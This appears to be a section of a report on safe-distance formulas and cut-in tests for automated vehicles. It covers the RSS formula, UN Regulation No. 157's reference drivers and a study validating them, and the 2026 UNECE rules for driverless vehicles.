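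The ego vehicle follows at speed *v*ᵣ, and the vehicle in front drives at speed *v*f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes at *b*ₘₐₓ while the ego vehicle accelerates at *a* for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at *b*ₘᵢₙ. The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front vehicle's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

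Suppose both vehicles travel at 29 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b*ₘₐₓ = 8 m/s².

| Ego vehicle's assumed braking | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 75 m | 2.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 37 m | 1.3 s |

Assuming that the ego vehicle brakes comfortably thus doubles the distance. In dense traffic, other drivers would move into a 75 m gap, and the ego vehicle would have to slow down after each lane change to restore it. With the shorter distance, the vehicle can keep up with traffic but must brake harder in an emergency.

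Reachable sets extend the idea to movement in every direction. If a planner assumes a neighbouring car can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then after *t* seconds the car can be anywhere within 4*t*² metres of where it would have been at constant speed. That is 4 m after 1 second, more than a lane's width, and 36 m after 3 seconds. A vehicle that had to avoid all those positions for 3 seconds could not drive on a motorway. Planners therefore narrow the set by assuming, for example, that drivers steer gently, stay on the road and keep to their direction of travel. Another option is to check only that the ego vehicle would still have room to stop or move away if the other car did something unexpected.

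*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) combines this idea with contingency planning. Its planning problem covers all road users, whether or not the sensors can see them, and every action they could feasibly take. The Cruise car needed this kind of allowance for the hidden front section of the bus.

Such rules are usable because they make assumptions about other drivers, but rare manoeuvres can break those assumptions. The RSS formula covers a front vehicle that brakes hard but not one that reverses. A planner that assumes drivers keep to their direction of travel does not account for a wrong-way driver. Keeping the required distance also does not stop others from hitting the vehicle, as happened to a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Tempe.

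### The cut-in test in UN Regulation No. 157

The regulation for automated lane keeping systems uses similar calculations. These systems drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Under the text published by UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must avoid a cutting-in vehicle if three conditions hold:

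- The other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.
- At that point, the time to collision is greater than *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where *v* is the closing speed.

The formula amounts to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m, so the system would have to avoid the car that cuts in 15 m ahead. At 20 m/s the limit is 2.02 seconds, or 40 m. Below these distances the system does not have to avoid a crash. Apart from a general requirement to show "anticipatory behaviour", the cut-in rule therefore tests whether the system reacts quickly to a movement that has already begun, and a system could meet it without forecasting any lane change.

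*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a skilled and attentive driver. The regulation offers two models of such a driver, and both can brake but not steer.

| | First reference driver | Second reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in | when the other car's centre is 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | when the other car's sideways speed and the gap suggest a collision |
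| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s, if the time to collision is under 2 s | up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a crash is near |

Suppose the car in the example is 1.8 m wide and moves sideways at 1 m/s from the centre of a 3.5 m lane. The first reference driver starts braking about 0.4 seconds after the tyre is 0.3 m past the marking, and the gap stops shrinking at 1.8 m. The driver would hit a car that cut in less than about 13.2 m ahead. The rule's limit of 11.8 m is therefore slightly stricter than its own model of a careful driver could meet at this sideways speed.

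Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both reference drivers with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on US roads. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. They removed the volunteer's braking, kept the volunteer's car at constant speed, and let each reference driver respond instead.

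The first reference driver generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, and Olleja and colleagues suspect it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. They conclude that neither represents a competent and careful driver well.

The regulation's formulas make that suspicion plausible. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, and a car 40 m ahead in the next lane travels at 20 m/s and drifts towards it at 0.4 m/s. If both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the second reference driver brakes at 4 m/s², although 1.3 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision even if the car did move over. This driver's safe distance has the same form as the RSS formula, so the result also shows how a worst-case rule can make a vehicle over-cautious.

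The comparison counted only cases in which the human drivers avoided a crash, which favours them, although crashes made up only three of the 685 events originally selected. An earlier study had also excluded cases in which the driver was distracted or swerved.

### The new regulation for driverless vehicles

The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted a broader set of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part, draft Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months of 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) notified them. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

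The other part is a global technical regulation for countries, such as the United States, that use a different agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory decides whether to bring all or part of it into national law.

The rules require a manufacturer to show, in a structured, evidence-backed argument called a safety case, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They don't fix the test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), and they contain no equivalent of the cut-in formula. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* confirm that the rules rely more on safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria.

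GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the guidance that treats the careful driver as a general idea. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would count as better than the others. This avoids writing a flawed reference driver into law, but it makes manufacturers' results hard to compare. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raised a similar objection to the draft, calling the comparison with a hypothetical driver insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise without independent review.

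### Is a rare manoeuvre "reasonably foreseeable"?

Regulation No. 157 does not list which manoeuvres are foreseeable, but its guidance on critical situations covers three: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The guidance omits reversing cars and U-turns, which is partly reasonable because the systems drive only on motorways. But the cut-in rule also doesn't cover a car that cuts in and then brakes, because it assumes a steady speed. The regulation accepts that a system might not avoid every collision in conditions outside the regulation's specific tests, but forbids the system to switch off or change its strategy unreasonably.

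The answer also depends on whether "foreseeable" describes a type of event or a particular occasion. Everyone knows that some drivers run red lights or drive the wrong way, so these manoeuvres are foreseeable as types, but almost nobody could foresee which driver will do so next. If the word refers to types, nearly every manoeuvre in this report is foreseeable, and the legal question becomes whether the collision was preventable.

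On that reading, a manoeuvre's rarity does not by itself excuse a collision. A careful driver behind the pickup that was towed backwards through Phoenix would not have needed to predict its path, because it was visibly sticking out into the lane. A careful driver in the Cruise car's position in 2022 might have doubted that a car approaching a right turn at 40 mph would make the turn. Wrong-way driving is also foreseeable, but the collision with the wrong-way driver in Tempe was probably not preventable.

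A standard based on human drivers may also be too low for an automated system. According to the regulation, such a system could prevent some collisions that the reference drivers could not, and forecasting a cut-in 2.5 seconds ahead is one way to do that. The draft global rules that Consumer Reports reviewed require manufacturers to report critical events after deployment. If authorities share those reports, companies will find it harder to call a manoeuvre unforeseeable when another company's software has already failed to predict it.
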